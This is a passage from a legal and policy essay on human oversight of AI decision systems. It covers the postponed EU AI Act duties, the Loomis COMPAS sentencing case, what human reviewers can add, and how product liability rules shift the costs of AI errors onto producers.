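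Most of this is not yet in force. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Listed uses, such as credit assessment | Regulated products, such as medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14: oversight by design | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
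| Article 26: duties of organisations using the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86: explanation | 2 August 2026, at least on paper | Not covered |

The amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the listed uses as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that its customers can't use the right before then. The radiologist's patient won't have it at all, because Article 86 excludes medical devices.

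The amendments also exempt most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption gives vendors a reason to keep selling an old model when a redesigned one might be more accurate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to products covered by safety rules that protect people at least as well, so the oversight rules for bleed detectors may change before they take effect.

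Article 14 protects the radiologist's power to override but doesn't require evidence that her overrides help patients. A hospital could require that evidence by reading "competence" in Article 26 to include a good record of overrides. But Article 26 doesn't require such a strict reading, and many hospitals will probably treat a training course as enough.

### A secret score at sentencing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known ruling on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The commercial tool COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

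Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy while the vendor kept its method secret, and that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, not on group statistics. The court rejected his appeal, noting that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to use it to determine the sentence, including whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they may overrate the risk of minority defendants, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers hadn't designed it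 for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If that is true, the score was harmless but unnecessary. An appeals court would have difficulty checking, because a judge sentencing someone with a serious criminal record nearly always has enough other reasons for a long sentence. A judge who wants to follow a score therefore has an incentive to say little about it. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants still doesn't know by how much.

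Both *Loomis* and *SCHUFA* depend on whether a score determines the result. The European court had better evidence because it could rely on a pattern in banks' decisions, whereas the Wisconsin court considered one judge's account of one sentence. A better test would compare a judge's sentences for many defendants with similar records but different scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, which suggests that judges don't usually just obey them.

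The secrecy was also avoidable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct COMPAS that suggest it works roughly like a simple weighted sum. If that is right, the vendor could have shown Loomis how COMPAS calculated his score, and Wisconsin could have refused to use the tool until the vendor did so.

### What a less accurate reviewer can add

The case against relying on human reviewers is strong. Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system and can't see how it reaches its results seems especially badly placed to oversee it. If she approves everything, the results don't change, and if she regularly substitutes her own judgment, they get worse.

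Noll (2021), in *AI, Law and Human Responsibility*, gives another reason to expect the reviewer to approve everything. He argues that when people believe a system does a job better than humans, they treat its answers much like legal rules, which they follow unless someone shows that they shouldn't. A right to human review gives little protection if the reviewer starts from that presumption.

Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to be more accurate than the system on ordinary cases, because she is there to catch gross failures. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and any competent person would notice 10 of its 100 errors, such as a result attached to the wrong patient's scan. If the reviewer corrects 9 of those 10 and leaves every other case alone, the number of correct cases rises to 909, and she can do this without knowing the system's reasons.

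If she also overrules the system whenever she disagrees with it, the score falls back to roughly her own 80% and the benefit is lost. Even the limited version of her job requires her to stay alert through about 100 cases for each one that needs her. An automatic check that the patient's name matches the scan might catch some of those cases more reliably.

A reviewer can also listen to the applicant and learn things the system doesn't know, as with the nurse's phone call about the contrast dye. The woman who couldn't get a phone contract might have told a reviewer that the agency had her old address, or had confused her with someone else. This information helps most when the reviewer uses it to correct the data and runs the system again. If the reviewer hears a sympathetic story and guesses that the applicant will pay, she is substituting her own prediction for that of a better predictor.

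Being heard matters to people for other reasons too, but human decision-makers don't always listen well. Noll warns against comparing AI with an ideal judge who has unlimited time, when real courts may be badly overworked. He cites a 2018 study of 800,000 American asylum cases in which an algorithm predicted about 80% of outcomes from only the judge's name and the applicant's nationality. Noll concludes that the evidence in each case matters less than lawyers think. That goes a little too far, since nationality, unlike the judge's name, is evidence about the danger an applicant would face at home.

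The remaining defence of human review is that it keeps someone answerable. An official who has to sign a refusal can be questioned about it on appeal, and may think harder beforehand. But if she couldn't have known the system was wrong, her signature mainly exposes her to blame. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to make the organisation answer for its choice of system, and to ask the reviewer only about what she could have noticed or heard.

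These defences justify a narrower job for reviewers than the laws describe. A reviewer with clear instructions to look for impossible results, hear objections and correct data could protect people even if she defers to the system on everything else. Green would require public agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. This shouldn't be difficult for a hospital or court that already records overrides.

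### Making producers pay

If reviewers can't catch most of a system's mistakes, the law could put more pressure on the company that built it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless.

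A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong answer alone doesn't make a detector with a published accuracy of 90% defective, because nobody can expect it to be right every time. But the same detector might flag 40 of every 100 healthy patients who have had contrast dye, compared with 10 of every 100 who haven't. If hospital records showed this and the producer had given no warning, a patient who had needless surgery because of a false alarm after dye would have a good argument that the detector was defective, even if nobody could explain why dye leads to more false alarms.

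The directive also makes it easier to get and use such evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the producer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The producer can try to rebut the presumption. These rules shift part of the difficulty caused by opacity to the producer, whereas the patient bears most of it in an ordinary negligence case.

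The directive slightly strengthens doctors' incentive to defer. If the radiologist follows a false flag and the patient is injured, he may be able to recover full compensation from the producer. Her mistake doesn't reduce what the producer owes him, and the producer can't use a licence to avoid that liability. If she rejects a correct flag, the product has worked, so his family can sue only her or the hospital. She is liable for her own negligence in both cases, but she gains a co-defendant only if she follows the system. Producers also have a reason to make their detectors flag more scans, since a missed bleed is likely to cost them much more than a needless scan.

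A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, including those against users of AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presumed that a defendant's fault had influenced what a system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It might not have helped the radiologist's patient much. Berz notes that its drafters saw no special difficulties for liability when a clinician acts on AI advice. She disagrees, because a clinician can't easily question advice that rests on spurious correlations or on statistics nobody can follow.

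Without that directive, national negligence law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals, and still puts the same pressures on them. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but Berz points out that an AI system isn't an employee. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused phone contract or a longer prison sentence. People harmed in those ways rely on rules about decisions and explanations.

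Noll would go further and impose strict responsibility for certain kinds of AI. He argues that people and algorithms increasingly work together so closely that lawyers can no longer say who was responsible for a result. That is too pessimistic, since someone still chose the system and its threshold, but his proposal doesn't depend on this argument. If a producer had to pay for every harmful error, whether or not the system was defective, patients wouldn't need to explain anything about the system, and the producer would save money by preventing errors.

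However, strict liability that applied only to AI could discourage hospitals from using the better predictor. Suppose each error causes 1,000 euros of harm. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors, and its producer pays for all of them, which adds 100 euros to the cost of each case. The doctor makes 200 errors, but if only 50 are negligent, she or her insurer pays 50 euros per case. The system would cause half as much harm but cost twice as much in compensation. A hospital comparing these costs might keep the doctor, and the victims of her 150 errors that weren't negligent would get no compensation.

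A fund that compensated patients for every serious diagnostic error, whether a person or an AI system made it, would avoid this. If hospitals and producers paid into the fund according to the harm their errors caused, the more accurate method would also be the cheaper one. The radiologist would then have less reason to follow or reject a flag for her own protection, provided the fund replaced lawsuits against her.
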